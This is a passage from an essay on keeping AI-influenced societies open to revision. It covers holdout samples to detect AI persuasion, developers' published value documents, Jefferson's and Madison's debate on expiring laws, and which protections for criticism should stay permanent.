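Secrecy can't help if the AI has already changed what people think. To detect this, a country could keep a random sample of adults, say one in a hundred, off limits to any AI that argues about politics. If 38 per cent of the sample opposed a ban and only 5 per cent of everyone else did, the AI's conversations would be the most likely explanation. The true effect would probably be larger than the gap, because people in the sample would still talk to neighbours whom the AI had persuaded. A quiet period before each vote, when no AI argued about politics, might also help, since most of the effect of a single conversation with AI fades within months.

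Even if an answer is protected from interference, nobody is obliged to act on it, so critics would also need a guaranteed hearing. This could be provided by paid advocates who see the same data as the AI, or by a rule that those in charge must publish a reply before renewing anything. Either measure could easily be turned into a formality. The Catholic Church had an official whose job was to argue against proposed saints, but such an official could do little if the listeners had already made up their minds.

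### What developers have written

AI companies already publish documents that set out their models' values, and they expect to revise these documents. Anthropic published a constitution for its models in January 2026, and writes in it that parts will probably look mistaken later and that it intends to revise them. Anthropic asked outside experts and its own models for comments, but the company decides what goes in the document. It also advises great caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that nobody could take back.

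Some of the limits Anthropic sets for its models are meant to hold whatever anyone asks, including the ban on helping a group seize power illegitimately. That ban may not cover an elected majority, but Anthropic also wants its models to avoid damaging people's ability to think for themselves and to govern themselves together. In the assisted-dying example, an AI that wore down the 40 per cent minority one person at a time would arguably damage both.

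OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the versions published in late 2025, OpenAI rules out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or undermining people's part in civic life, with no stated exception for popular governments. Earlier that year, it compared the document with the views of about 1,000 people from several countries and changed some passages as a result. OpenAI chose the questions and which changes to accept, so this too was level 1.

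Neither document gives the public a vote on revisions. This protects minorities because a majority can't simply vote the limits away, but it also leaves them vulnerable because a company can remove the limits in the next edition of its document, perhaps at the request of a government that buys its models.

### What has to stay fixed

Under Jefferson's plan, every law expires after 19 years, including the one that requires this, so the next generation could replace that law with a permanent one. Every method in this section has the same problem. Repeated surveys keep an AI's values open to revision only while nobody can cancel the surveys, and critics can force a vote only while criticism is legal. Keeping everything else open to revision therefore requires a few permanent rules, such as those protecting the surveys and the right to criticize.

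In their Forethought paper, Finnveden and colleagues admit that building an institution open only to endorsed sources of change, such as voting, might require some of the same methods as locking in a particular set of values. They add that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from being locked in later. A country whose voters could abolish free criticism at any election would be open to change in one sense, but it might soon lose that openness.

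The argument for making a rule against banning criticism permanent is that wrongly dropping the rule is harder to correct than wrongly keeping it. A country that wrongly keeps the rule puts up with some harmful speech, but critics can still argue against the rule. Once the rule is dropped, the people who would have pointed out the mistake may be unable to. The Corwin Amendment would have permanently protected slavery, and a permanent ban on assisted dying would also fix an outcome, but a rule protecting criticism leaves both questions open.

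This distinction is useful but not always clear. Software can show dissenting messages to fewer people without banning them. A doctor who explains exactly how to end a life painlessly may be criticising the ban or helping someone break it. The more ways of silencing people the rule covers, the more often someone has to interpret it, and whoever does so can change what it means without amending it. An AI that reset itself to its founders' interpretation would prevent such drift, but it would also keep their blind spots. The American founders who wrote a guarantee of free speech in 1789, for example, did not extend it to slaves.

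Madison saw that the problem goes deeper. Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, replied in February 1790 that majority rule is itself a convention, which in strict theory everyone must first accept. Nobody asks each new adult to agree to it. Unless silence counts as consent, he argued, people born into a society wouldn't be bound by its majorities at all. A majority therefore can't object to every fixed rule merely because it never voted for it, since its own authority rests on one. (The same reasoning could excuse almost any inherited rule, and silence means little where people are afraid to speak.)

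Madison was more worried about good laws lapsing. Property rights would lose value as their expiry date approached, and people who wanted to restore the old arrangement would fight those who wanted a new one. Renewing a good law would be as hard as repealing a bad one, because both would face the same obstacles. Some debts, such as money borrowed to repel an invasion, also benefit people not yet born. Madison still liked the principle as a restraint on the living generation, but thought Congress was unlikely to adopt it.

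His objection is stronger for rights than for debts. A gay couple could hardly plan a life together if their marriage came up for renewal every five years. If a country has 50 laws protecting minorities, and each has a 95 per cent chance of renewal every five years, the chance that all 50 survive the first round is about 8 per cent. After a century, only about 18 are likely to be left.

Routine renewal can weaken a good law too. Under the US Voting Rights Act of 1965, places with a record of keeping black citizens from voting needed federal approval before changing their election rules. The requirement had an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress renewed it for 25 years, by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate, without updating the formula that determined which places it covered. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula as out of date.

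It would make sense to put expiry dates on rules that stop people from living differently, but not on rules that let them object. A ban on assisted dying would then need renewal, while the right to campaign against it would stay in force. Supporters of the ban would reasonably answer that it protects sick people from pressure to die, and that if it lapsed, someone who wanted to live could die. Temporarily extending the ban while the country debated it would partly address this concern, provided the extension couldn't be renewed indefinitely.

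Someone also has to guard the rules that stay fixed. An elected majority can undermine a constitutional court, as Fidesz did in Hungary, and a single AI model could go wrong everywhere at once. Suppose that a court, a citizens' jury and an AI under foreign control must all agree before anyone can weaken the rule protecting criticism. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing when it shouldn't, all three will wrongly agree only once in a thousand attempts. But if each also has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing a sensible change, at least one will refuse about 27 per cent of the time. That seems acceptable for one or two rules about criticism and honest counting, but requiring the same agreement to change any part of the legal code would make the three guardians the new rulers.
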